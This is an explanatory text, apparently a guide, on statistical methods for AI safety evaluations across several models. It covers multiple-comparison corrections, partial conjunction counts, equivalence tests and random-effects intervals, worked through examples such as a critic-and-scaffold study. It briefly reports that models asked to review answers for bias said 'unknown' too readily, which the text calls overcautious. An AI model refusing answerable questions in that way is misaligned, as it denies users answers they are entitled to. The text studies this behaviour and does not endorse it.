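Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method gives the model with the kth smallest p-value a limit of 0.05 × k/6 and checks the models from the largest p-value down. The sixth model fails because 0.40 is above 0.05, and the fifth fails because 0.045 is above 0.0417. The fourth passes because 0.030 is below 0.0333, and the three models with smaller p-values then pass too, for a total of four. This means a model can pass with a p-value above its own limit. If the third p-value were 0.028 instead of 0.020, it would be above its limit of 0.0250, but the third model would still pass because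 the fourth does.

This method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of claims that are false. The share counts as zero when researchers make no claims. The 5% guarantee holds if the tests are independent, or if they have a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a high result on a model where the instructions don't work never makes high results on the other models less likely. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli keeps the guarantee under any kind of dependence by dividing all the limits by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/6, which is 2.45. Only the first of the six models passes that version.

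With thousands of tests and weak dependence between them, the actual share of false claims tends to be close to its expected value, so at a 5% false discovery rate readers can expect about 5% of the claims to be false. The rate is a rougher guide for a study of six models. If the study makes four claims, the false share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and an average of 5% could mean that one study in five has one false claim and the rest have none. If the intervention is useless on all six models, any claim at all makes the share 100%, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

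*Mind the GAP* reports results separately for six fields, which gives a real example with only six tests, one per model. A cautious analysis treats each field as one observation, so that repeated answers and similar prompts within a field don't count as independent evidence. A paired t-test on the published rates, comparing the safety version with the neutral one, gives two-sided p-values of roughly 0.0002 for GLM, 0.0007 for GPT-5.2, 0.004 for Kimi, 0.007 for DeepSeek, 0.017 for Grok and 0.025 for Claude. The first four results remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, and all six do after a Holm correction. The fields share the same seven types of request, so they are less independent than this analysis assumes, but it still supports the six main results far better than the pooled tests do.

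Stricter limits reduce statistical power. Suppose a one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level. At Bonferroni's limit for six tests, the chance falls to about 54%, and researchers would need about 70% more independent test requests to get back to 80%.

### Tests that share the same requests

Researchers usually give every model the same requests, so the tests comparing the models depend on one another. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared every pair, for six tests in total. Over 2,000 repetitions, uncorrected tests falsely found at least one difference 19.2% of the time, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests. The Bonferroni correction lowered the rate from 19.2% to 4.2%.

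That reduction comes mostly from overlap between the pairs. Each model appears in three of the six pairs, so a lucky score for one model affects three tests at once. The shared questions explain little of the reduction, because comparing four models that each answered separate questions would still produce a false claim about 20% of the time. The simulated rate therefore does not apply to a study like *Mind the GAP*, where each of the six tests of the safety version compares a model only with itself.

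In that kind of study, the six estimates are dependent because they share the same requests. If the researchers happen to choose many requests on which extra instructions help, all six estimates will be too high. For six one-sided tests of a useless intervention, the chance of at least one false claim is 26% if the test results are uncorrelated, about 19% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 5% if they are perfectly correlated.

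Correlation between the tests concentrates false claims in fewer studies, but the average stays at 0.3 per study (six tests times 5%). Studies with at least one false claim would average about 1.1 false claims without correlation and about 1.6 with a correlation of 0.5. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence when they all answered the same requests, even though the study is less likely to make any false claims.

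Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that common corrections can be too strict when comparisons share test items. With six tests, Bonferroni is only slightly too strict. At a correlation of 0.5, its true error rate would be about 3.9%, compared with just under 5% if the tests were independent.

Researchers can recover some of that loss by estimating the limit from their own data. In *Mind the GAP*, they could randomly swap the neutral and safety labels for whole prompts, repeat the tests, and record the smallest p-value. After thousands of rounds, they would set the new limit at the value that only 5% of the recorded p-values fall below. Making the same swaps on all six models in each round preserves the dependence that comes from sharing prompts. But if researchers want the result to hold for other fields, they would have to swap the labels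 for whole fields, and six fields allow only 64 combinations.

### Which tests belong in the family

A correction covers only the tests that researchers include in it, which statisticians call the family. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had to decide how to group 2,496 tests into families. They told eight models to adopt one of 13 styles, such as friendly or professional, and another model judged whether the answers also changed on the other 12. Asking for a friendly style, for example, often made answers less professional. Checking each style against the other 12 took 156 tests for each model in each of two kinds of conversation.

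The researchers treated each combination of model and conversation type as its own family, which gave 16 families of 156 tests each. Without a correction, 1,798 tests were significant, compared with 1,400 under Holm and 1,347 under Bonferroni. If none of the effects were real, about 125 of the 2,496 uncorrected tests would still be significant by chance. Both corrections removed many more than that, so many of the lost results are probably real effects with too little evidence behind them. Cho and colleagues similarly argue that a strict correction does not show that the effects it rejects are absent, or that the ones it keeps are large or important.

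Separate families of tests suit someone who uses one of the eight models and wants to know about that model. The chance of any false claim is at most 5% within each family, but it could reach 56% across all 16 if the families were independent. A claim about the whole study would need a single family of 2,496 tests, with a Bonferroni limit of 0.00002.

The same result can pass or fail a Bonferroni correction depending on how many tests it is grouped with. On Llama 3.1 8B, asking for a professional style in task-related conversations made the answers less friendly, with a p-value of 0.0025. This result fails among 156 tests, where the limit is 0.00032, but would have passed among the 18 tests in *Mind the GAP*.

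When a safety intervention is tested on several models, there are usually at least three reasonable ways to correct for many comparisons. Suppose a laboratory tests ten interventions on six models each. It could correct over the six models for each intervention (a Bonferroni limit of 0.0083), over the ten interventions for each model (0.005), or over all 60 tests (0.00083). Correcting over models suits a claim that a particular intervention works, and correcting over interventions suits choosing the best method for one product. If the laboratory plans to announce whichever of the 60 results looks best, it needs to correct over all 60.

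Researchers may also run more tests than they report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on a general knowledge test to see whether each model differed from the next one in the ranking. That involves eight comparisons, but Chandrahas corrected for all 36 possible pairs, because a ranking compares every model with every other. With the Holm correction, three of the eight gaps were not significant. Correcting for only eight comparisons would have given the same result, because the other 28 gaps are large and pass before the Holm procedure reaches the doubtful ones.

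Benjamini–Hochberg lacks this protection against adding easy tests. Suppose the researchers with the six p-values add six comparisons with an instruction that encourages unsafe behaviour, all with p-values below 0.0001. Holm passes those six first and then applies its original limits to the rest, so it still passes two of the original tests. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the p-value of 0.045 now ranks eleventh out of twelve, with a limit of 0.0458, so it passes. The number of successful models rises from four to five, although the researchers have no new evidence about the fifth model.

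*ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark study from outside safety research, fits this pattern. It tested 36 correlations between benchmarks across 16 models. Of the six correlations between one new measure and older benchmarks, three were significant both without correction and with Benjamini–Hochberg, but none were significant with Holm. At least 25 of the other correlations also passed Benjamini–Hochberg, which raised its p-value threshold to at least 0.039, close to the uncorrected 0.05.

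The number of models on which an intervention appears to work also depends on how many versions of it are tested on each model. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make models point out mistakes in their own reasoning. They presented a wrong claim from the model's reasoning as if it had come from another source, such as the user or a calculator. They tried four versions of this intervention on each of 12 combinations of model and task, and reported a significant improvement in 10 of the 12.

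A combination counted as a success if any of the four versions worked. The tests were two-sided, so a useless version had a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement. If all four versions were useless and the tests were independent, a combination would have about a 10% chance of success, so about one of the 12 could have succeeded by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the Holm correction to all 48 tests. After the correction, 28 tests were significant, and the number of successful combinations fell from 10 to 9. The combination that dropped out involved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where only one version had reached significance. Many of the improvements exceeded 50 percentage points, so the correction changed the result for only one borderline combination.

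### Whether to correct at all

Some statisticians reject these corrections altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman did so in his 1990 paper *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. The corrections assume that chance could explain every result in the data, which Rothman thought a poor starting point for studying nature. They also reduce false claims only by missing more real effects. Rothman thought scientists should be willing to follow some false leads rather than overlook important findings.

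Part of this argument applies well to safety instructions. Nobody expects an explicit order to check for authorization to have exactly zero effect on six models, and the drop in power from 80% to 54% is a drawback. But an instruction can also do harm, and a one-sided test guards against calling a harmful one helpful. Rothman's argument is strongest when someone will follow up each lead. A researcher who wrongly thinks an instruction helps Kimi can rerun the test next week, but a company that relaxes another safeguard because of the same result may not discover the error until the agent leaks something.

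A second position is that whether to correct depends on the claim. Rubin (2021) gives the example of a researcher who tests whether men drink more than women, young people more than older people, and the English more than Italians. If the researcher wants to claim that at least one of these is true, they have three chances to be wrong and should correct for them. If they draw a separate conclusion about each, Rubin sees no reason to correct, since the combined error rate concerns "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking."

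The statistician John Tukey, who pioneered corrections for multiple tests, accepted a similar exception in 1953. A doctor who diagnoses one patient from a blood test should not need stronger evidence just because the same technician tested other patients that day. A company that uses only GPT-5.2 is in much the same position, because its decision concerns one model and testing five others doesn't make that model's result less reliable.

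On this view, the same six p-values lead to different conclusions for different claims:

| Claim | Rule at the 5% level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It works on the third model, chosen in advance | 0.020 must be below 0.05 | passes |
| It works on at least one model | the smallest, 0.001, must be below 0.0083 | passes |
| It works on every model | the largest, 0.40, must be below 0.05 | fails |

The claim that the intervention works on all six models needs no correction for many comparisons, because it requires all six tests to pass. If the intervention is useless on even one model, that model's test has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all six pass can't exceed 5%.

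Critics of Rubin's position can reply that readers combine results even when a paper draws a separate conclusion for each model. The paper's abstract may still say that the intervention "works on five of six models", and readers will take the five as a list they can rely on. If the intervention is useless on three of the models and the tests are independent, testing each model at the 5% level will put at least one of those three on the list 14% of the time. A regulator who approves every model on the list needs a guarantee for the whole list, which Holm's correction provides and separate tests at 5% do not.

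The exception for a single model also does not cover a company that looks at the results for all six and then picks the model with the smallest p-value. If researchers hide the failed tests, readers can't correct for multiple comparisons properly because they don't know how many tests to correct for. Some statisticians argue that no correction is needed if a hierarchical statistical model estimates all the effects together.

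Few evaluation studies report enough statistics for this dispute to arise. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any. If researchers publish every p-value, the number of tests they ran and how the tests share requests, readers can apply whichever correction fits their decision.

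## Language-processing methods on many datasets: counting where an effect holds

Holm's correction gives researchers a list of the models on which an intervention works. If they only need to know how many models it works on, they can often support a higher number than the list contains. Dror and colleagues applied this idea to language processing, where researchers often compare two methods on many datasets and count the wins. The datasets correspond to the models in a test of a safety intervention.

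### Ten significant results out of twelve

In one example from Dror and colleagues, a program learns from Amazon reviews of one kind of product, such as books, and then judges whether reviews of another kind, such as kitchen appliances, are favourable. Four kinds of product give 12 ordered pairs. The researchers compared a new method with an older one on each pair, using 2,000 test reviews per kind of product.

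| Way of counting | Pairs on which the new method is better |
|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | 11 of 12 |
| p-value below 0.05 | 10 of 12 |
| Their procedure, at 95% confidence | at least 6 of 12 |

The third count is a lower limit, so it doesn't show that the other significant results are false. The procedure behind it overstates the true number at most 5% of the time, a guarantee the raw count of ten lacks. Dror and colleagues also simulated 100 comparisons, some correlated, between equally good methods. Counting significant results produced at least one false win in 94% of simulations, compared with about 5% for their procedure.

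Researchers still use raw counts. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, recorded its predictions before the final test. One prediction would hold if a measure was above zero in at least 7 of 12 models, or if its confidence interval was above zero. If each model's result were a coin toss, 7 or more would be positive 39% of the time. The measure was above zero in 9 models, and 9 or more would be positive by chance about 7% of the time. The confidence interval was also above zero, so the claim did not depend on the count.

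### Requiring success on every model

The claim that an intervention works on every tested model requires only that the largest p-value be below 0.05. The six p-values that illustrated Holm's correction (0.001, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.40) fail because of the 0.40. The safety instructions tested by Cartagena and Teixeira meet the requirement, since the largest of the six p-values from the cautious analysis by field was 0.025.

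Requiring the test on every model to succeed becomes harder to satisfy with each added model. If the intervention works on all of them and the tests are independent with 80% power each, all the tests succeed 64% of the time with two models, 41% with four, 26% with six and 11% with ten. Using the same test requests for every model helps because the tests then tend to succeed together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the tests, all six succeed about 48% of the time. For six independent tests to all succeed 80% of the time, each would need about 96% power, which takes roughly 90% more requests per model.

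If a rule requires success on every model, the model with the weakest evidence most limits the chance of passing. When the tests on five models each have 95% power and the test on a sixth has 40%, the chance of passing all six is only 31%, so extra requests help most on the sixth. The rule also gives a laboratory a reason to test fewer models, since adding one can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse. It therefore needs to specify which models a laboratory must test.

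The power is so low because the test has to guard against passing an intervention that works on five models and is useless on the sixth. If the intervention is useless on all six, the chance that all six independent tests pass is only 1 in 64 million.

Tran and Leung (2025), in *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies*, simulated four studies that all had real effects. The chance of confirming an effect was 100% for at least one study and for at least two, 89% for at least three, and 37% for all four. When they tested up to 250 effects at once with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the chance of confirming an effect in all four studies fell towards zero, while the chances for the weaker claims stayed fairly steady. A laboratory that screens many interventions on four models would have the same problem confirming that an intervention works on all four.

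### Testing for at least u of n models

In 2008, Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller published the partial conjunction test, a general test of whether an effect is present in at least u of n models. It covers claims between "at least one" and "every". Researchers sort the p-values, drop the u − 1 smallest and combine the rest into a single p-value.

The best results can be dropped because they can't help settle the question. Suppose the claim is that an intervention works on at least four of six models. The null hypothesis is that it works on at most three, so even three very large effects with tiny p-values are consistent with it. The evidence against the null hypothesis has to come from the other three models.

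If the null hypothesis is true, the intervention is useless on at least three models. When both sets are sorted, each of the study's three largest p-values is at least as large as its counterpart from any three of those models. If a combining rule passes the p-values from three such models at most 5% of the time, it will therefore pass the study's three largest p-values at most 5% of the time.

Researchers can choose among several combining rules. The Bonferroni form multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number of p-values that remain:

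p = (n − u + 1) × p(u)

Here p(u) is the uth smallest p-value. Fisher's form uses the product of the remaining p-values. For "at least four of six", these are 0.030, 0.045 and 0.40, and their product is 0.00054. If the intervention did nothing on those three models and the tests were independent, the p-values would behave like three random numbers between 0 and 1. The product of three such numbers is this small about 2% of the time, so the combined p-value is 0.020.

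A third rule, named after Simes, multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number remaining, the second smallest by half that number, the third smallest by one third of it, and so on. The smallest of these products is the combined p-value.

| Claim | Bonferroni | Simes | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 of 6 | 0.006 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |
| at least 2 of 6 | 0.045 | 0.045 | below 0.001 |
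| at least 3 of 6 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| at least 4 of 6 | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| at least 5 of 6 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| all 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Researchers count the models the intervention works on by reading down the p-values from the top and stopping at the first one above 0.05. The Bonferroni and Simes p-values support an effect on at least two models, and the Fisher p-values support an effect on at least four. Trying several values of u needs no further correction, because if the intervention works on exactly three models, the count can be too high only if the test for "at least four" passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

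The Bonferroni form always gives the same count as Holm's procedure, so researchers who use it can also name the models. In the product reviews, the sixth smallest p-value was 0.0038, and multiplying it by 7 gives 0.027, which passes. The seventh was 0.0119, and multiplying it by 6 gives 0.071, which fails, so the count stopped at six.

A study can also fix u in advance at less than the total number of tests. With 80% power on each of six independent tests, a study using the Bonferroni form would confirm "at least five" about 42% of the time and "at least four" about 63%, compared with 26% for all six.

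### When the tests are not independent

The six p-values support an effect in two models or in four, depending on whether the tests are independent. Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, explains that Bonferroni's rule is valid under any kind of dependence, Simes' rule under certain kinds of positive dependence, and Fisher's rule only under independence.

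Safety studies usually give every model the same requests, and related models may respond alike, so Fisher's count of four would be hard to defend in most such studies. Suppose the intervention clearly works on three models and has no effect on the other three, whose test results have a correlation of 0.5. Fisher's form would then wrongly support "at least four" roughly 10% of the time instead of 5%. In Dror and colleagues' simulation of 100 comparisons, Fisher's form found at least one false win 23% of the time. They used Bonferroni for the product reviews because each set of test reviews appears in three of the 12 pairs.

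Wang and Owen tried a compromise on data about new blood-thinning drugs. The data covered 18 overlapping subgroups of patients, so a woman over 75 would count in the results for both women and older patients. The drugs had a significant benefit in 15 subgroups, and the Bonferroni form supported a benefit in at least 12. The compromise used Fisher's rule within each set of subgroups that shared no patients, such as men and women, and Bonferroni across the sets. It made the p-value for a benefit in at least two subgroups about eight times smaller, but the count stayed at 12.

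### Whether a better test exists

Wang and Owen also asked whether another test could use the discarded p-values. They considered only valid tests in which a smaller p-value never weakens the case for the claim. Under fairly mild conditions, they showed that for every such test, there is one at least as powerful in every situation that combines the p-values in each possible group of n − u + 1 models and keeps the largest combined p-value. If the test treats all models alike, this is the same as dropping the u − 1 smallest p-values and combining the rest. Researchers can therefore gain power by choosing a better combining rule, but not by including the dropped p-values.

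Without that restriction, more powerful tests are possible, but they are absurd. For example, with two-sided tests on two models, researchers could also declare success on both whenever both p-values were above 0.95, and the false claim rate would still be at most 5%. Wang and Owen reject such tests because nobody would accept two very weak results as evidence of success.

Even the sensible tests can give odd results. Wang and Owen compare two sets of five p-values. In one, the three smallest are practically zero and the fourth is 0.049. In the other, the four smallest are all 0.048. For the claim "at least four of five", the second set counts as slightly stronger evidence under the test, although all four of its successes are borderline. They explain that the test measures the number of effects, not their size. Very strong results on three models therefore provide almost no evidence about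 a fourth.

### What the number leaves out

A count doesn't measure the size of the effects. If the tests are large enough, an intervention that lowers the unsafe rate by half a percentage point on each of six models can be counted as working on all six, while one that lowers it by 30 points on only three of them can be counted as working on three at most.

The count from Fisher's rule also doesn't show which models the method works on. If the tests are independent, the six p-values support "at least four", but it would be wrong to name the four models with the smallest p-values, because the 5% guarantee covers only the number. The count may be enough for a researcher deciding whether a method is worth developing, but a company deciding whether to use it on a particular model needs that model's own result.

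The count can be useful when an average depends on a single result. Jaljuli, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying replicability and consistency in systematic reviews*, re-examined a medical meta-analysis of 17 studies that had found a significant overall effect. Leaving out one particular study made the effect non-significant, and the partial conjunction test supported a positive effect in at least one study but not in at least two. They caution that failing to reach two is not evidence against an effect, since the studies may have been too small.

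A count of successes can also hide harm. In another example, Dror and colleagues compared two methods of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on in 23 languages. The differences were significant in 11 languages, and Fisher's form supported at least 16, which they reported as evidence for the newer method, MIMICK. But in their own table of accuracies, MIMICK scored higher in only 13 of the 23 languages, and seven of the 11 significant differences favoured the older method. The p-values apparently came from tests of whether the methods differed, regardless of which was better. If we count only differences in MIMICK's favour, the Bonferroni form supports three languages.

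One-sided p-values prevent this mistake, but "at least four of six" can still be true when the intervention harms the other two. Djordjilović, Sofer and Dreyfuss (2025) make the same point in *Directional replicability* about tests for effects in a shared direction. If three of four studies have a positive effect and the fourth a negative effect, the claim "at least three in the same direction" is true even though the studies disagree.

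Researchers who don't know an effect's direction in advance usually test for both benefit and harm, then double the smaller p-value to account for running two tests. In their main result, Djordjilović and colleagues proved that, with the Bonferroni form and independent studies, the doubling is unnecessary if the claim covers more than (n + 1)/2 of the n studies. For six models, that means four or more.

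To look for harm directly, Jaljuli and colleagues count twice, once for benefit and once for harm, and allow each count half of the 5% error rate. With the six p-values, this stricter level of 0.025 lowers the Bonferroni count of benefiting models from two to one, while Fisher's count stays at four. Neither method finds any model that was harmed. *Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller and Solari, 2023) presents a more powerful version for independent tests. This version gives lower limits on the number of studies with a benefit and the number with no benefit or with harm, and it can also identify individual studies.

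In a small study, a count of zero harmed models is only weak evidence that no model was harmed. In the invented example of six models, the unsafe rate on model F rose from 6% to 10%. Even if that rise were real, a study with 200 requests per model, using the Bonferroni form with half the error rate, would count F as harmed only about 12% of the time.

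## A critic added to six models: an average that hides opposite effects

Unlike a count of models, an average takes the size of each effect into account, but a gain on one model can cancel a loss on another. In a 2026 study, a second copy of each model checked the first copy's answers for unsafe content. Averaged over six models, the check lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points, which passed the study's test for practically no change. But two of the models lost 3.9 points and another gained 3.8.

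The author first described the results in a post early in the year, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, then revised the study in October. Some figures changed considerably, and the revised ones replace those in the post.

### Four set-ups and four tests

The study compared scaffolds, programs that organise how a model works on a request. In the direct set-up, the model just answered. In the critic set-up, the only one meant to make answers safer, the model wrote an answer and a second copy with different instructions checked it for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content. The first copy could then revise the answer once. A third set-up, ReAct, let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. The fourth, map-reduce, split each question into smaller ones, answered them separately and combined the results.

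| Test | Questions | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | a correct answer about people from different social groups, or "unknown" if the passage doesn't say |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | a true answer instead of a common misconception |
| Sycophancy | 500 | an answer that doesn't just echo the user's opinion |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look harmful |

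Each of six models answered 2,617 questions in four set-ups, giving 62,808 answers. The author excluded 2,696 of them and analysed the remaining 60,112. Of the excluded answers, 2,000 were sycophancy answers that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results for Gemini cover only three of the four tests.

The author pre-registered the study, publicly recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, and also published a list of departures from the plan. A configuration error halved the maximum answer length for the scaffolds, and the author used a simpler regression than planned. The author also added a sixth model, Mistral Large 2, after registration. Without it, the critic's average change across the other five models is only −0.2 points.

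| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with critic | Change with ReAct | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +0.6 | +1.0 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −3.9 | −0.8 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +3.8 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −3.9 | −2.8 | −6.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −1.3 | −2.0 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −0.2 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
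| All answers pooled | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

### Testing for the absence of a difference

Researchers often report that nothing changed when a test finds no significant difference from zero. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes this as a common error, and the scaffold study contains an example of why it is wrong. Five models answered ten factual questions about AI with and without answer options. The share of correct answers differed by only 1 point, which was not significant. But with only ten questions, the 95% interval ran from −16 to +15 points, so the data could not rule out a large difference in either direction.

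An equivalence test starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the true change is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance. The author set the margin at 2 points and used the standard method, two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of the first test is that safety fell by 2 points or more, and that of the second is that it rose by 2 points or more. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the change is smaller than 2 points in either direction. As with a claim about every model, this needs no correction for multiple tests.

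Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2 gives the same answer as running both tests. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end. The critic's interval ran from −1.4 to −0.3, so the critic passed.

The critic's change was also significantly different from zero, with a p-value of 0.017 after a Holm correction. The two results are compatible. The critic probably did lower the average a little, by about one safe answer in every 119, but by less than the margin. Four comparisons from the study show all the possible combinations:

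| Comparison | Change (points) | Interval | Different from zero? | Shown to be within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, all tests | −0.8 | −1.4 to −0.3 (90%) | yes | yes |
| ReAct, BBQ only | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 (90%) | no | yes |
| Map-reduce, all tests | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 (95%) | yes | no |
| Factual questions without answer options | −1.0 | −16 to +15 (95%) | no | no |

*Replication of null results* describes choosing the margin as the method's main challenge. The scaffold study used 2 points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to release a system. With a margin of 1 point, the critic would have failed. The same margin can also mean different things on different models. A drop from 98% to 96% safe answers doubles the number of unsafe ones, while a drop from 70% to 68% raises it by about a fifteenth.

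The result also depends on which tests went into the average. With the critic, safety rose by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and 2.1 on sycophancy, but fell by 7.6 on BBQ and 0.5 on the refusal test. The average falls to about −3.2 without TruthfulQA and rises to about +2.3 without BBQ, both outside the margin. DeepSeek's overall change was only +0.6, but it lost 9.6 points on BBQ and gained 9.7 on TruthfulQA.

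The loss on BBQ came from questions where the passage gave the answer. Accuracy on those fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on questions with no answer in the passage rose slightly. A further experiment suggests that reviewing answers for bias led the models to say "unknown" too readily. When stronger instructions told them to do this review, the share answering "unknown" to questions that had an answer rose from 9% to 32%. The score counts these answers as unsafe, although many people would call them overcautious.

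### Testing whether the models differ

An equivalence test on the average can't show whether an intervention has similar effects on every model, but an interaction test can check this. The study first assumed that each scaffold multiplies the odds of a safe answer (the number of safe answers divided by the number of unsafe ones) by the same factor on every model. It then let the factor vary between models, which added 15 terms to the calculation, and tested whether all 15 could be zero.

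If each scaffold had the same effect on every model, the test statistic would average 15 and exceed 25 only 5% of the time. The actual value was 493, but it covers all three scaffolds, and the large differences under map-reduce probably account for much of it. A rough version of the test for the critic alone, recalculated from the published rates, gives about 27. If the critic had the same effect on every model, this value would average 5 and exceed 11 only 5% of the time, so the models responded differently to the critic too.

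Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale. If a scaffold multiplied the odds by the same factor on every model, models with different starting rates would still change by different numbers of percentage points. But a loss on Mistral and a gain on Llama are different effects on any scale.

In a rough calculation, the losses on GPT-5.2 and Mistral and the gain on Llama are each statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.003 or less against a Bonferroni limit of 0.0083 for six tests. The calculation treats the direct and critic answers as separate samples, which probably overstates the noise because each model answered the same questions both times. By the same calculation, only Gemini's change would pass an equivalence test of its own.

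The changes for DeepSeek and Opus are neither clearly different from zero nor clearly within 2 points of it. Even if the critic had no effect on a model, an equivalence test would need roughly 8,000 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the change is within 2 points. That is three times as many as this study used, although comparing the answers question by question would reduce the number.

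### Treating the models as a sample

The study's narrow interval for the average treats the six models as fixed, so it covers only them. A random-effects model also allows for variation in which models are studied. It divides each result into three parts:

observed effect = average effect + the model's own deviation + noise

In symbols, the measured effect on one model is y = μ + u + e, where μ is the average effect over a wider population of models. The deviation u is the difference between that model's true effect and μ, and its standard deviation, τ, is the between-model spread. The noise e comes from testing a limited number of questions. Analysts usually assume that u follows a bell curve. Meta-analysts use the same equation when each effect comes from a separate paper. It can also be estimated with Bayesian methods.

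If the noise has a standard deviation of σ on each of n models, the standard error of the average is

SE = √((τ² + σ²) / n)

The fixed analysis leaves out τ, which more questions cannot reduce.

The intervals here are recalculated from the study's six published changes, because the study did not fit this statistical model. For the critic, the changes have a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 2.9, which divided by √6 gives a standard error of 1.2. The multiplier for a 90% interval with six models is 2.02, so the interval runs from about −3.2 to +1.6. It extends past −2, so the critic now fails the equivalence test. ReAct narrowly fails too, with an interval from −2.4 to +0.9.

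The critic's average effect on these six models, over these tests, is still very probably within 2 points of zero, but its average effect on models in general may not be. If its effects on further models had the same mean and spread, it would take 19 such models to pass the equivalence test.

The standard deviation of 2.9 includes noise of about 1.2 points per model, by the rough method above. Removing the noise leaves a τ of about 2.7, so most of the spread appears to be real. The interval for the average stays the same because it has to include both the noise and the real differences between models. Gemini's result covers only three tests, and leaving Gemini out widens the 90% interval to between −4.0 and +2.2. Six models are also too few to estimate the spread well, and under the bell-curve assumption the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 7.2.

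### Predicting the effect on another model

A company that wants to add a critic to a seventh model needs a prediction interval. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, use a multiplier of 2.57 for six cases, slightly smaller than the 2.78 in the older version of the formula. Using the full standard deviation of 2.9 for the spread gives

−0.8 ± 2.57 × √(2.9² + 1.2²)

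or about −9 to +7 points. Removing the noise from the spread narrows this only to about −8 to +7, and using the older multiplier widens it to about −10 to +8.

Siemens and colleagues also recommend reporting the share of comparable cases in which the effect would be large enough to matter. Using the study's margin of 2 points, their method estimates that about 36% of models would lose more than 2 points, 21% would gain more than 2, and 43% would fall in between. The six tested models split similarly, with two large losses, one large gain and three smaller changes.

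These percentages are less precise than they look. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated thousands of meta-analyses to test how well prediction intervals cover the true effects. A 95% interval should cover 95% of them, but only on average over many repetitions. In one simulation with five studies, about 60% of the intervals from the most reliable method covered more than 99% of the effects, while a few covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. Simpler formulas like the one above often covered less than 95% even on average. Siemens and colleagues suggest that five studies may be enough for a narrow question with large, similar studies, but that broader questions need at least ten.

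Siemens and colleagues also describe a check that Borenstein proposed. If a prediction interval includes both benefit and harm, the tested cases should contain evidence of both. The critic's results do, with a clear gain on Llama and clear losses on GPT-5.2 and Mistral.

In medicine too, prediction intervals often lead to different conclusions from averages. Mátrai and colleagues reanalysed seven trials of the antidepressant vortioxetine, which lowered scores on a 60-point depression scale by an average of 3.6 points more than a placebo. The 95% interval for that average was 2.2 to 5.0 points, a clear benefit. But the widest of their prediction intervals ran from an improvement of 8.1 points to a worsening of 0.9, so some groups of patients might get no benefit.

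### Map-reduce

Treating the models as a sample changes the map-reduce result even more. The study reported a pooled loss of 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −8.1 to −6.4. The six models' changes have a standard deviation of 7.2 and a mean of −7.0, which differs slightly from the pooled figure because equal weighting gives Gemini more influence. The recalculated 95% interval runs from about −14.6 to +0.6, and the p-value rises from almost zero to about 0.06, so the result is no longer significant at the usual level.

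Some analyses use a multiplier of 1.96 instead of the 2.57 that suits six models, but 1.96 is correct only when the spread is known exactly. With 1.96, the interval would run from −12.8 to −1.2 and the loss would look significant. *Random effects meta‐analysis* cites earlier work showing that conventional intervals of this kind can be falsely precise.

Four of the six models lost at least 6 points with map-reduce, and the losses on DeepSeek and Opus were far too large to be noise, so map-reduce isn't shown to be safe even though the average effect is no longer significant. The wider interval means only that six results this different give little information about the average over other models. The prediction interval for a seventh model is about −27 to +13 points. The upper end is less trustworthy than the lower one because no tested model gained more than 0.9 points. The +13 comes from assuming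 a bell curve, which is symmetric around the average.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

The largest reversal in the study came from map-reduce on the sycophancy test. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion. It leaves out Gemini, whose answers came from the wrong version.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
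| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
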